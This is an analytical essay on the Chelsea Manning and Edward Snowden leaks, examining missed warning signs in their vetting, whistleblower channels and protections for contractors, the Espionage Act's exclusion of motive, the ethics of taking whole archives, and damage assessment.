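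Adkins testified that he thought Manning's work was important to the mission and wanted to keep her working as an analyst. He could not remember exactly why he had not recommended removing her clearance. He also thought her therapist was dealing with the problem she raised in her e-mail, and he worried that the photograph would circulate among the staff if he passed it on.

In April 2010, Manning also told a superior officer that the helicopter video WikiLeaks had just released looked like one she had seen on a classified site. The remark, which The Washington Times calls a "tip-off", sounds damning in hindsight, but Manning was an analyst with permission to use SIPRNet, and several colleagues had watched the same video at work, so anyone in the section might have recognised it.

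### Conduct and stigma

The newspaper's list of warning signs mixes Manning's violence with her sexuality, the photograph and a fairy wand she kept on her desk. Overturning a table of computers or hitting a colleague is a reason to review any soldier's position, but being gay or transgender has no bearing on whether someone will leak documents.

Balonek's expected testimony has the same problem. Besides Manning's distress, it covers an iPod that he found on a bunk and looked through to identify the owner, which held photographs of Manning at what appeared to be a gay pride parade. The photographs are irrelevant to her reliability, though his finding them suggests how little privacy she had.

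Under military rules, Manning could not fully explain her distress to a superior without risking her career. Until September 2011 the military could discharge soldiers for saying they were gay, and it did not let transgender people serve openly until 2016. Adkins had a fair reason not to share the photograph, but he could have reported her behaviour without mentioning it.

Stigma may also have added to her isolation. O'Brien records that at the December 2011 hearing, Manning's roommate, Eric Baker, agreed that she had said things that made him think she was gay. He had told her it was best if they did not talk, and their conversations were mostly about whether to turn the lights on or off. Baker did not accept the suggestion that she had no friends, but he had seen her with other people only at meals.

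Mental health is a harder case. Severe distress can affect judgement and the ability to work, so taking a person off classified work for a time may be sensible. But if soldiers expect to lose their clearances for seeing a therapist, fewer will go, and their supervisors will know less about who is struggling.

Soldiers with mental health problems may avoid care because they fear stigma. In 2004 the Army psychiatrist Charles Hoge and colleagues published a survey of soldiers and marines from four combat infantry units. Only 23 to 40 per cent of those who screened positive for a mental disorder had sought care. Those who screened positive were about twice as likely as the others to fear stigma if they sought it.

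After the leaks, an Army directive allowed the Surgeon General to share information from medical sources with staff looking for insider threats, within the limits of privacy law (Federation of American Scientists, 2013). This could have brought a specialist's advice about Manning to someone outside her unit, but it could also discourage other soldiers from asking for help. More information might not have changed the outcome in her case, because a supervisor already knew about the problems.

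### The Army investigation and the discipline that followed

In December 2010 Army Secretary John McHugh put Lieutenant General Robert Caslen in charge of a six-member inquiry into how the Army had selected and trained Manning, and whether superiors had missed signs that she was downloading documents she did not need. Investigators interviewed scores of people, many of them at Fort Drum.

CBS News quoted an official familiar with the inquiry who described "serious leadership failures" and "gross negligence" in Manning's supervision in Iraq. The inquiry did not fault her recruitment or original clearance. This makes sense if, as the official told the *Post*, something had happened in her personal life after she joined, because an investigation before her enlistment could not have found it. But the official was anonymous, and the quotations were published before Caslen delivered his findings.

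The Army later released a report on the investigation. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Inside the Ring*, the report identified several lapses in security and personnel procedures that let Manning stay in the service and reach classified files. The article's main theme is a cultural divide between Army leaders and a "largely unpatriotic and valueless" generation of young soldiers. That divide explains this case poorly, because Manning leaked and the other analysts in her section did not, though most of them were presumably of about her generation.

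The Army said it had taken "appropriate action" against 15 people but, citing privacy, did not say what most of them had done. Some details came out in court:

- A board reduced Adkins in rank because he had "failed to take proper steps" over Manning's problems. He appealed, refused to testify at the December 2011 hearing, and retired in October 2012.
- Captain Lim, who took over the intelligence section in February 2010, received a letter of admonishment. Caslen told him that he should have known about Adkins's handling of the matter. Lim replied that Adkins had never told him about Manning's e-mail.
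- Captain Cherepko received a letter because he had not made sure that the SCIF had proper certification. He had told investigators that the Army gave his team "just enough knowledge to screw things up".

Balonek was expected to testify that Adkins controlled every personnel decision in the section. He was also expected to admit that the Army had appointed him the SCIF's special security representative, that his duties included starting derogatory reports, and that he did not carry out those duties. If the summary of his testimony is accurate, Adkins was not solely to blame. Sergeant Balonek kept urging him to act but could have started the process himself.

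Manning's lawyers argued that she would never have leaked the files if the Army had withdrawn her clearance. This is probably true, since she would have lost access to them, and it is a fair criticism of her superiors. It excuses Manning much less, because the Army's decision to let her keep her clearance did not give her permission to misuse it.

### Snowden's record at the CIA

Snowden's warning signs were milder and more spread out than Manning's. The investigation for his first clearance, in 2005, found only one unfavourable item. A woman who knew him, whose relationship to him is redacted, did not recommend him for access. He had sought counselling, and the counsellor recommended him for a position of trust without reservations. He also passed a polygraph. On that evidence, granting the clearance looks reasonable.

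In March 2007 the CIA sent Snowden abroad (to Geneva, according to Gellman). His supervisor called him energetic and experienced with Microsoft systems, but immature, resistant to advice and unwilling to respect the chain of command. When he failed to get a more senior job, he questioned the selection board's judgement in e-mails to very senior officers.

Snowden's CIA supervisor recorded six counselling sessions (formal talks about his conduct) between October 2007 and April 2008. The House Intelligence Committee says that none of the records mention ethical objections to the CIA's work, and it describes no suspicion that he was taking documents.

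The committee also claims in its summary that Snowden "doctored his performance evaluations". Gellman, writing for The Century Foundation, says that Snowden had found a security hole in the personnel website and demonstrated it with his supervisor's permission, changing how his evaluation looked on the screen but not what it said. The full review partly supports Gellman, because it says that Snowden modified the software "by manipulating the font", which is not the same as falsifying an evaluation. Still, the CIA recalled him to see the head of its technical officers in Europe, so somebody senior objected to what he had done.

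In September 2008 Snowden asked to leave his post early. The CIA refused, but he flew back to the Washington area for medical appointments for himself and his fiancée. His supervisors recommended that he not return. In January 2009 the agency submitted a "fitness for duty" report, which assesses whether an employee has medical problems that affect his work. It also gave him a job near Washington so he could attend appointments.

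### The database check that came too early

Snowden was looking for another job at about the same time. Perot Systems sponsored him for NSA work on 25 March 2009, while he still worked for the CIA. On 31 March the NSA looked him up in Scattered Castles, the intelligence agencies' shared database of clearances, and found nothing against him. It approved his access on 7 April.

Snowden resigned from the CIA on 16 April. According to the review text that Atkinson reproduced, the CIA's security office updated his database entry on 20 April, twenty days after the NSA's check. The NSA did not learn of the change at the time, because the database did not alert agencies that had already looked someone up. Officials have since fixed this.

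The public version of the review blacks out what the CIA added. The emptywheel post *Working Thread HPSCI's Full Unbelievably Shitty Snowden Report* (2016) guessed that the addition was not very serious. The committee could not say whether the NSA would have treated Snowden differently if it had known about it.

But in September 2010, when Dell tried to move Snowden to a job supporting the CIA's computer systems, the agency refused him access because of the entry in Scattered Castles. Dell put him on leave for three months and then gave him a sales and engineering job on a CIA contract that did not require a clearance. Gellman says that in this role Snowden regularly met the heads of the CIA's technical branches to discuss what they needed.

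Bad timing explains only part of what went wrong. When the NSA made its check, the CIA had known about Snowden's six counselling sessions for nearly a year and about his unauthorised trip home for several months. The NSA might have learned more by calling his supervisors than it did from the database. Snowden returned to NSA work in early 2012, well over a year after the CIA had turned him down. The public review does not explain whether the NSA saw the database entry then or decided that it did not matter.

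### The 2011 reinvestigation and USIS

Snowden was due for a new background investigation in the autumn of 2010. The Office of Personnel Management, which ran most such investigations for the government, used a contractor, US Investigations Services (USIS). USIS finished the job in May 2011 and reported nothing unfavourable, although the CIA had refused him access eight months earlier.

In August 2013 the National Counterintelligence Executive, an office that coordinates protection against spies, reviewed USIS's background check of Snowden and judged it incomplete. USIS had not tried to verify his employment at the CIA or speak to his supervisors there. It had not independently checked his report of a past security violation, and had found no character references beyond the two he had named, his mother and his girlfriend.

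USIS omitted basic steps that did not depend on foreseeing a leak, such as contacting Snowden's last government employer and recognising that his mother might be biased. The reviewers did, however, already know what Snowden had done, which made it easier to see what USIS should have asked.

USIS began as the government's own investigations branch, which OPM privatised in 1996. Blake Percival, a former manager at the company, sued it in 2011 under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue over fraud against the government. The Justice Department joined the case and filed its own complaint in January 2014.

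The department alleged that between March 2008 and September 2012 USIS sent OPM at least 665,000 investigations, about 40 per cent of the total, as finished without the quality review its contract required. The company's staff called this "dumping", and the department alleged that USIS did it to increase revenue. In August 2015 USIS's parent company agreed to give up at least $30 million that it claimed OPM owed it. The settlement left the allegations unproven.

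USIS completed Snowden's reinvestigation during the years covered by the lawsuit, but that does not show that it skipped the review of his file. If it did, that would help explain why nobody sent the file back, since a competent reviewer should have noticed that the only references were his mother and girlfriend.

The NSA had one more chance to vet Snowden before he moved to Hawaii, when he took a counterintelligence polygraph. The first attempt was inconclusive, and he passed the second. The inconclusive result did not prompt the agency to gather more information about him. Polygraphs often give unclear results, so the first test was weak evidence against him, but passing the second was not strong evidence in his favour either.

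### Hindsight and the value of warning signs

Anyone who reads Manning's or Snowden's file after the leak knows the outcome, which may make it seem more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a historical conflict and estimate how likely various outcomes had been. People he told which outcome had occurred rated it as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

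The warning signs were common. In a survey by Hoge and colleagues, 9.3 per cent of troops questioned before deployment to Iraq met the screening criteria for depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. After duty there, the figure was between 15.6 and 17.1 per cent. At the pre-deployment rate, a brigade with 2,000 network users would have had about 190 who met the criteria. Violence like Manning's was much rarer than distress, but armies regularly deal with violent soldiers, and very few of them leak archives.

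Research on insiders seldom measures how well warning signs predict a leak. In 2005 the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme studied 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders and found that most of the culprits had behaved in a concerning way at work beforehand. To know how likely an employee who behaves this way is to become a saboteur, researchers would also need to know how many employees behaved the same way and did no harm. Leakers are so rare that the harmless group is bound to be far larger.

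Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers proposed a more careful approach in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, in 2015. They described a "critical path" on which personal vulnerabilities, stress, concerning behaviour and a poor response by the organisation build on one another, but stressed that most people with the vulnerabilities never become a threat. The model fits Manning's case well, especially the poor response. But it also draws on known cases, so its fit to another one is weak evidence that it would have identified her beforehand.

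Many offices have someone in technical support who behaves much as Snowden did in Hawaii, though in hindsight such ordinary traits can easily look like warnings. Colleagues remembered him as smart, arrogant and introverted. He often arrived in the afternoon and blamed late nights playing video games. In June 2012 he installed a software patch that crashed servers, and when a manager sent round a sarcastic e-mail, he replied to everyone and copied in an executive several levels higher. He apologised after the weekend, and the manager accepted.

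One colleague recalled that Snowden had defended Manning, which sounds much more ominous. But the same colleague also said that Snowden did not believe the NSA was violating Americans' privacy and had no qualms about the legality of its work. The second memory would have reassured any investigator who heard both. (All of this reached the committee at second or third hand.)

The strongest warning sign in Snowden's earlier NSA work was that he had tried to get information about the Iraq war that was outside his duties. Unlike signs about his personality, this one concerned access to secrets. But curiosity is common among intelligence workers, and the colleague who remembered the episode may not have thought much of it at the time.

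By December 2009, Manning had damaged equipment and frightened colleagues, so her supervisors had good reason to reconsider her position whether or not they suspected her of anything. Moving her to other work for a while would have protected the files and might also have helped her. But the brigade would have lost an analyst it needed, and the move would have been hard on her if the Army had treated it as a punishment.

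It is less clear what the NSA should have done about Snowden. His insubordination at the CIA was a good reason to ask questions, but a careful adjudicator might still have cleared a skilled technician who got on badly with managers. A complete reinvestigation, or the continuous vetting that the government later introduced, would have given the adjudicator more information. But in May 2011 neither would have revealed a plan to leak, because there is no good evidence that he had one by then.

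## Motives and the channels for reporting wrongdoing

Manning and Snowden both say they leaked because of what they read at work, a motive that no background investigation could have uncovered beforehand. Critics usually reply that insiders with such concerns should report them through official channels. Whether that reply is fair depends on what Manning and Snowden tried first and what those channels could have done with a complaint.

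### Manning's reasons

Manning gave the court a different reason for almost every batch of files. She thought the war reports showed what the fighting was really like, including an obsession with capturing and killing people on lists, and she hoped they would start a public debate about American foreign policy. The helicopter video troubled her because the crew seemed to enjoy killing and the military had not given the footage to Reuters, which had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. She believed Guantanamo held men whom officials knew to be innocent or unimportant. She saw "backdoor deals" in the cables, and she had read an argument from after the First World War that the world would be better off without secret pacts.

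Manning also had personal reasons. She had no close friends in the brigade, and chatting with her WikiLeaks contact gave her an escape from the pressure of the deployment. She later realised that the friendship had meant more to her than to him. But her political reasons were probably sincere, since she had given Lamo similar ones in May 2010, before she needed to persuade a judge. She told him that the public could not make informed decisions without information.

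Before going to WikiLeaks with the war reports, Manning called the *Washington Post* and spoke for about five minutes to a woman who said she was a reporter. The woman said that the paper might be interested, but that senior editors would decide only after seeing the material. Manning then left a message on the *New York Times* tip line and heard nothing back. She thought of visiting the office of Politico, a political news site, but snow made travel difficult. She describes no attempt to raise the war reports with a supervisor, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or a member of Congress.

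Manning's one internal complaint concerned 15 Iraqis the police had detained over a pamphlet. In early March 2010 an officer asked her to find out who they were. She found no links to militias or terrorists, and an interpreter's translation showed that the pamphlet criticised corruption in the Iraqi prime minister's cabinet. When she reported this to officers in the brigade's operations centre, they told her to "drop it" and help the police find more print shops. She complained to the other analysts and to the senior sergeant in her section, but nobody acted. Fearing that the police would torture the men, she sent the documents to WikiLeaks two days before the Iraqi election.

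Manning told Lamo that this episode had made her rethink the world more than anything else. But it happened a month after she uploaded the war reports, and also after she sent the helicopter video, so it cannot explain why she started, though it may help explain why she went on to copy the Guantanamo files and the cables.

Manning had other options. The Military Whistleblower Protection Act of 1988 forbids retaliation against service members who report suspected lawbreaking to an inspector general or a member of Congress. The pamphlet case would have suited such a report, although an inspector general was unlikely to act before the election. The war reports would have suited it much less, because Manning mainly objected to how the United States was fighting, which is a matter of policy. At her sentencing hearing she told Judge Lind, "I had options and I should have used these options." She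 was asking for leniency at the time, but she was probably right about the pamphlet case.

### Snowden's reasons

Snowden objects to mass surveillance but not to all spying. *Snowden Testimony Before the European Parliament* (Wittes, 2014) reproduces his opening statement, in which he said that spying "serves a vital purpose and must continue". He argued that collecting data on people without suspicion violates their rights and wastes investigators' time. His example was Abdulmutallab, who boarded an airliner with a bomb after his father had warned the US government about him.

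The House Intelligence Committee, by contrast, called Snowden a "disgruntled employee" who had often clashed with managers in the press release announcing its review, and its chairman said he had acted "after perceived slights by his superiors". The evidence for this motive is mostly that the downloads began about three weeks after he was reprimanded over the software patch. That is weak evidence, because he had been quarrelling with managers since 2006 without leaking anything, and the manager in this quarrel had accepted his apology.

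Still, Snowden's searches for files about his own job application seem to reflect resentment or ambition more than concern for privacy. He may well have had both kinds of motive.

Snowden said his "breaking point" was Clapper's testimony of 12 March 2013, when Senator Ron Wyden asked whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans and Clapper answered, "No, sir." But Snowden had contacted Greenwald three months earlier, and by the committee's dates he had already been downloading files for eight months. The testimony could have persuaded him to go through with a leak, but it could not have been his reason for starting to prepare one.

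### The "ten distinct officials"

Snowden told the European Parliament in March 2014 that he had reported the programmes to more than ten officials, none of whom did anything about them. A few months earlier, he had told the *Washington Post* that from October 2012 he had raised his misgivings with four superiors and shown about 15 other colleagues a map of how much data the NSA was collecting in each country.

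The House Intelligence Committee asked the intelligence agencies for Snowden's communications with their lawyers, compliance staff and inspectors general, and found no evidence to support the claim. It concluded that none of his colleagues or supervisors remembered him questioning the legality or morality of American intelligence activities. That conclusion is too sweeping, because earlier in the review text that Atkinson reproduced, the committee reports that a colleague from a previous NSA posting remembered him saying the government had overreached on surveillance. The colleague also recalled that Snowden thought it was illegitimate to collect data from individuals' personal computers.

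In June 2016 VICE News published more than 800 pages of NSA records it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Some of Snowden's colleagues had told investigators that they had discussed the Constitution and online privacy with him, but none said he had mentioned a specific NSA programme.

The closest Snowden came to a written complaint was an e-mail to the NSA's general counsel on 5 April 2013. He asked whether presidential orders had the same legal weight as laws passed by Congress, as a training slide seemed to suggest. A lawyer replied that orders cannot override a statute and invited him to call if he wanted to discuss it. Snowden filed the reply and did not respond.

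VICE News argued that Snowden's e-mail was more significant than the NSA had admitted, because several people in two departments had handled it. Susan Hennessey (2016), in *VICE's Vice*, concluded from the same records that two offices were only deciding which of them should answer a simple question. She had worked in the general counsel's office at the time, though not on matters involving Snowden. She seems right about the e-mail. It contains no objection to any programme, and Snowden sent it four months after he first contacted Greenwald, so it cannot have been an attempt to use official channels before going to the press.

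The NSA was less sure of its records than its public statements suggested. One official told the general counsel that he could not give "100% assurance" that nobody had overlooked a message. After releasing the e-mail, senior officials learned of two more contacts between Snowden and compliance staff. In one, he had helped an officer open a file. In the other, he had complained about trick questions in a Section 702 training course he had failed.

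Snowden most likely talked informally about surveillance with people at work but never made a complaint that anyone had a duty to investigate. Such conversations would not appear in the records, and his colleagues had reasons to forget them once he became notorious. A written complaint, however, would have left a record. He told *Vanity Fair* that he had raised some of his concerns by e-mail, but he has never published such a message, even though he left with an enormous collection of NSA documents.

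Snowden knew how to complain formally. In November 2006, less than three months after joining the CIA, he surveyed his fellow trainees about morale and pay and sent the results to one of the agency's ten most senior executives. His supervisors then called him in for counselling, and he asked the CIA's inspector general to protect him from "reprisal for speaking truth to power". The office replied within a day and referred him to an ombudsman, and he withdrew the complaint. The committee treats this as proof that he knew about the channels. He may also have learned that using them causes trouble. In the reprimand of June 2012, an NSA official told him that contractors must never "call out or point fingers at any government manager".

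### What protection a contractor had

Several overlapping rules governed reports of wrongdoing in intelligence work between 2010 and 2013.

| Rule | Who could receive a report | Coverage of a contractor like Snowden | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department regulation 5240.1-R (1982) | Lawyers and inspectors general | Yes, according to the committee | Leaders had to prevent "adverse action" |
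| Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act (1998) | An inspector general, then the intelligence committees | Yes | None in the Act itself |
| Section 2409 of Title 10, before July 2013 | Congress, inspectors general and some other officials | Yes, for wrongdoing related to a defence contract | Yes |
| Presidential Policy Directive 19 (October 2012) | Supervisors, agency heads and inspectors general | Not against being fired; unclear for clearances | Yes, for government employees |

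The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 mainly sets out a reporting procedure, despite its name. An employee or contractor takes an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first notify the head of the agency and must follow instructions for contacting them securely. Urgent concerns include serious violations of law and false statements to Congress, but not differences of opinion about public policy.

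The House Intelligence Committee claimed in its summary that laws and regulations in force at the time "afforded [Snowden] protection", but its full review makes a weaker case. In the review, the committee concedes that the 1998 Act does not explicitly prohibit reprisals, and instead cites "a measure of informal source protection by Congress". It also says he was "likely" covered by Section 2409, but acknowledges that he never made a claim related to a contract.

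The Defense Department regulation required staff to report questionable intelligence activities and told leaders to ensure that nobody suffered for doing so. The committee inserted "or contractor" when quoting it, which is defensible because the regulation uses "employee" to include people acting for an intelligence agency. An official who handled whistleblowing for the intelligence agencies' inspector general also told the committee's staff that the regulation covered Snowden. But a departmental regulation gives a contractor little protection. Snowden had no clear way to sue under it, and the NSA could have asked Booz Allen to take him off the contract without giving a reason.

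Snowden told the European Parliament that as a contractor he "was not protected by U.S. whistleblower laws". That describes the statutes more accurately than the committee's summary does. Gellman, writing for The Century Foundation, noted that the *Washington Post*, for which he also wrote, had examined the claim that Snowden could have relied on whistleblower protections and found it largely incorrect. Even without legal protection, Snowden could have taken his concerns to the committee, which says contractors routinely bring it complaints under the 1998 Act.

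The NSA had not explained the channels well. Boing Boing (2016), quoting the VICE investigation, reported that the inspector general's earlier guidance to staff covered only waste, fraud, mismanagement and abuse of authority. A notice went out in the spring of 2014, almost a year after Snowden's leaks, telling staff to report possible violations of law and citing the 1998 Act.

A bigger difficulty was that official channels led to people who already knew about the telephone-records programme. The intelligence committees had been briefed on it, and judges on the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had repeatedly approved it. Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, thought the public would be angry to learn how the government was interpreting the law, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining why. In 2014 the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, said that if Snowden had come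 to him, his office might have explained Snowden's "misperceptions" to him. A complaint about the programme would probably have ended there. This is a good argument that official channels could not have started a public debate about telephone records, but it does not show that they would have been useless for the many other subjects in the files Snowden took.

### Thomas Drake

Snowden has said that without Thomas Drake there would have been no Edward Snowden. Drake was a senior NSA official who objected after 2001 to Trailblazer, an expensive data-analysis programme, and to surveillance he considered illegal. He raised his concerns with his superiors, the NSA's inspector general and congressional investigators. He also helped the Defense Department's inspector general investigate a complaint about Trailblazer that three former NSA employees and a congressional aide had filed in 2002.

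Drake began communicating with a *Baltimore Sun* reporter in 2006. In July 2007 the FBI searched the homes of the four people who had filed the complaint, and that November it searched Drake's. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, including five counts under the Espionage Act for keeping documents at home. The case collapsed in June 2011. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a computer, and received a year's probation.

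Drake's case is weaker evidence that official channels were unsafe than Snowden's supporters often suggest, because the investigation followed his contacts with a reporter as well as his official complaints. He maintained that he gave her nothing classified. But investigators also searched the homes of the four people who had filed the complaint, and prosecutors charged none of them. In 2016 John Crane, a former official in the Defense Department inspector general's office, alleged that colleagues there had given the complainants' names to the Justice Department. If that is true, using the official channel exposed them to prosecutors. Even without Crane's allegation, a contractor reading about the case in 2012 had good reason to fear using that channel.

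### The law since 2013

The law initially got worse for contractors at intelligence agencies. Amendments to Section 2409 that took effect in July 2013, a month after the first Snowden story, extended protection to defence subcontractors but explicitly excluded people working for intelligence agencies. The exclusion came too late to affect Snowden, as the committee notes in a footnote to the review that Atkinson reproduced, but it would have affected the next person in his position.

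In July 2014 Congress turned much of Presidential Policy Directive 19 into law. The statute barred agencies from firing intelligence employees or revoking their clearances for reporting wrongdoing to an inspector general, an agency head or the intelligence committees. Contractors did not get equivalent protection against losing their jobs until January 2018, when Congress included it in the Act that renewed Section 702.

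This appears to remain the basis of the law in 2026, with some additions. A complainant who has exhausted an agency's process can ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case. The law also treats deliberately exposing a whistleblower's identity as retaliation. But the panel can only recommend a remedy, and whistleblowers cannot sue under the statute, which leaves enforcement to the president. The statute does not protect anyone who gives classified information to the press.

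The 1998 procedure had its most public test in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's telephone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence did not forward it within seven days, because the Justice Department had advised him that it was not an "urgent concern" under the law. The complaint did reach Congress, but only after the inspector general had told the committees that it existed. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. A contractor today has much better formal protection than Snowden had, but still depends on officials who may themselves be dismissed.

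### Why motive is no defence under the Espionage Act

The Intercept reported that Snowden would return to the United States for a fair trial in which he could argue that he had acted in the public interest. The Espionage Act does not allow that defence. Under the sections used against leakers, prosecutors must prove that the defendant wilfully gave defence information to someone not entitled to receive it. For information other than documents, they must also prove that the defendant had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. They do not have to prove that the defendant wanted to do harm.

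Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, was prosecuted under the Espionage Act in the 1980s for giving satellite photographs to *Jane's Defence Weekly*. He argued that Congress had meant the Act for spies, not for people who talk to the press. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 1988. At Manning's trial, Judge Lind excluded most evidence about motive from the part that decided guilt but could consider it at sentencing.

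The government defends this rule by arguing that a single employee cannot see all the consequences of a disclosure, and that a jury would need to see still more secrets to weigh them. But under the rule, the only differences at trial between someone who exposes a crime and someone who sells a codebook are the charges and the sentence.

Canada's Security of Information Act allows a limited public-interest defence. It covers people permanently bound to secrecy who reveal certain operational secrets to expose a crime by an official. They must normally have reported the crime first to a senior official and then to a review body, without getting a response in a reasonable time. Neither Manning nor Snowden would easily meet that condition.

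EUobserver's *Snowden to EU* reports that Snowden argued in a statement to a European Parliament hearing in September 2013 that public debate about surveillance should not depend on people willing to face persecution and exile. That is a strong argument for better reporting channels and for some kind of legal defence for leakers, but it does not settle how much material someone could take and still rely on that defence.

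### What the courts said about the telephone records

If American law allowed a public-interest defence, Snowden's best evidence would be two court rulings on the telephone-records programme. The government had relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it demand records "relevant" to an authorised investigation. It argued that everyone's call records were relevant because investigators might later need to search them for links to terrorists.

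In May 2015 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Congress had not authorised the bulk collection. It did not decide whether the programme was constitutional. A month later Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection that November.

The leak had made the lawsuit possible. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to have intercepted their communications. The American Civil Liberties Union could show that the NSA had collected its records, because it was a Verizon customer and the *Guardian* had published the Verizon order.

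The Ninth Circuit issued the second ruling in September 2020, in the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted of sending money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. Officials had presented his case as a success for the programme, and Wittes records Snowden mockingly telling the European Parliament that it was the programme's greatest success. The court held that the collection had broken the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and might well have been unconstitutional. It also found that officials had exaggerated the programme's role in the case, but it left the convictions in place.

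These rulings strongly support the disclosure of the Verizon order, but they do not cover the other programmes. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded in January 2014, by three votes to two, that the telephone programme lacked a sound legal basis. Six months later it found that the core of the Section 702 programme, which includes PRISM, was lawful. Much of the rest of Snowden's material concerned spying on foreigners abroad, which American law largely permits.

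### When a leak might be justified

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar set out five conditions for a justified leak. The disclosure should reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, and not threaten public safety disproportionately. The leaker should use the least drastic means available and come forward so that others can judge his or her motives. Sagar worries that a leaker with only part of the information may mistake a defensible policy for an abuse, and that nobody has elected the leaker to decide.

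The philosopher Candice Delmas accepts much of that worry. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015) she calls the practice "political vigilantism", because the leaker takes over a decision that belongs to public institutions. She thinks it can still be justified if the leaker acts with restraint and reveals something that citizens ought to know and debate. The second requirement is broader than Sagar's first condition, because revealing a lawful programme can meet it.

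In 2014, Yochai Benkler, a law professor who testified for Manning's defence, proposed a "public accountability defense" for leakers. It would protect a leaker who reasonably believed that the disclosure would expose a substantial violation of law or a serious systemic failure, took care to limit the harm, and used a channel likely to inform the public. Giving documents to experienced journalists would count in the leaker's favour.

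In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), David Pozen, another law professor, asked why the government punishes so few leaks. He counted only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in nearly a century under the Espionage Act, although officials leak constantly. He argued that tolerating leaks suits the executive branch, partly because it lets senior officials plant stories without admitting it. His argument makes it harder to treat any breach of secrecy as obviously wrong, but it does not justify bulk leaks, since the leaks that officials tolerate are usually selective and come from people who know what they are revealing.

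Snowden's flight complicates the comparison with civil disobedience. Jim Himes, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that fleeing and taking mostly irrelevant material were inconsistent with that "estimable tradition". Snowden met Sagar's condition of coming forward within days of the first story. Manning tried to stay anonymous, though she later pleaded guilty to some of the offences and spent nearly seven years in custody. Delmas has argued that evading punishment does not by itself make disobedience wrong. That seems right when the law would not let defendants explain why they disobeyed, though Himes's point about irrelevant material is harder to answer.

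### From some documents to an archive

The reasons for disclosing a document depend on what it contains, so they apply poorly to files the leaker has not read. The table applies this test to the main disclosures.

| Disclosure | Specific wrong it could expose | Could the leaker have reviewed it all? |
|---|---|---|
| Manning's file on the 15 detainees | Police detaining critics of the government | Yes |
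| Helicopter video | A possibly unlawful attack | Yes |
| War reports | A pattern across many incidents | No |
| Diplomatic cables | Scattered examples | No |
| Verizon order | Collection that two appeals courts later held unlawful | Yes |
| Snowden's whole collection | Some surveillance programmes, among much else | No |

The detainee file is the most justifiable of Manning's disclosures. The file was small, the matter was urgent, and she had already raised it with officers. It was also the disclosure that WikiLeaks chose not to publish, because her contact wanted more information to confirm the story.

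The war reports provide the best argument for taking a whole collection, because researchers can use a complete set to count civilian deaths, while a few reports would show only that some occurred. Iraq Body Count, a group that tracks civilian deaths, estimated that the Iraqi reports contained about 15,000 it had not previously recorded. But researchers need only dates, places and numbers of dead for a count, not every name and detail. In her covering note, Manning assured the recipient that the reports had "already been sanitized" of anything that could identify sources. She could not have checked this, and reporters soon found the names of Afghan informants in them. She also suggested waiting 90 to 180 days to work out how to release the data and protect sources, so she knew that the reports needed more review.

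Copying the cables is much harder to defend. Reading all 251,287 at one minute each would have taken Manning about 174 days without sleep, and she copied them in 13 days. They were also the only set she was not sure was harmless. Some proved valuable, and in 2012 the European Court of Human Rights referred to leaked cables when it ruled for Khaled el-Masri, a German the CIA had abducted by mistake. But a few useful cables do not justify taking a quarter of a million, and Manning could not have known about most of these benefits when she copied them.

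Snowden's claim to the *Guardian* in June 2013 that he had carefully evaluated every document he disclosed is hard to believe. When British police stopped Greenwald's partner, David Miranda, at Heathrow that August, officials said he was carrying about 58,000 classified British documents from Snowden's collection. Spending even one minute on each, too little for a careful evaluation, would have taken Snowden 24 forty-hour weeks.

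Snowden's better argument is that he left the choice of what to publish to journalists, who were more experienced and could ask the government about possible harm. They withheld most of the material. This makes publication more defensible, but the copying was still not selective. He still exposed the unpublished files to theft or loss, and the journalists had no clearance to hold them or secured rooms to keep them in.

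An insider may also argue that nobody can tell which files matter until experts have read them all. There is some truth in this, because a single document can look like an aberration and officials can say it is one, but the same reasoning would allow any employee with a suspicion to take everything within reach. Snowden could have supported the telephone-records story with the Verizon order and a small set of related documents, and the PRISM story with another small set. He had ten months to choose them. The public interest in those stories did not justify taking personnel files or military secrets as well.

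## Working out what was taken and what harm it did

After the Manning and Snowden leaks, officials had to find out which documents had got out, who had them, and what harm had followed or might follow. They call this kind of study a damage assessment.

Officials use the assessment to decide whether to change a code, withdraw an agent or warn an ally. It makes sense to assume the worst for those decisions, because underestimating the harm could get someone killed. But officials also use the assessment to tell Congress, a court or the public what happened, where a worst-case assumption is misleading. Many arguments about the two leaks come from treating precautionary assumptions as findings of fact.

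### Five sets of documents

Investigators have to distinguish five sets of documents, each of which should contain the next: those the leaker could have opened, those the leaker or the leaker's software did open, those that left the building, those that reached someone else, and those that became public.

| Set | Evidence of its size | Manning's cables | Snowden's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible | Account permissions | About 250,000 | Not public |
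| Accessed | Server and network logs | Apparently almost all | Not public |
| Copied out | Records of discs and drives, and the leaker's own equipment | 251,287 | Officially estimated at 1.5 million |
| Handed to others | Upload records, and what recipients hold | 251,287 | Disputed |
| Published | The public record | Almost all | Fewer than 1,500 by August 2016 |

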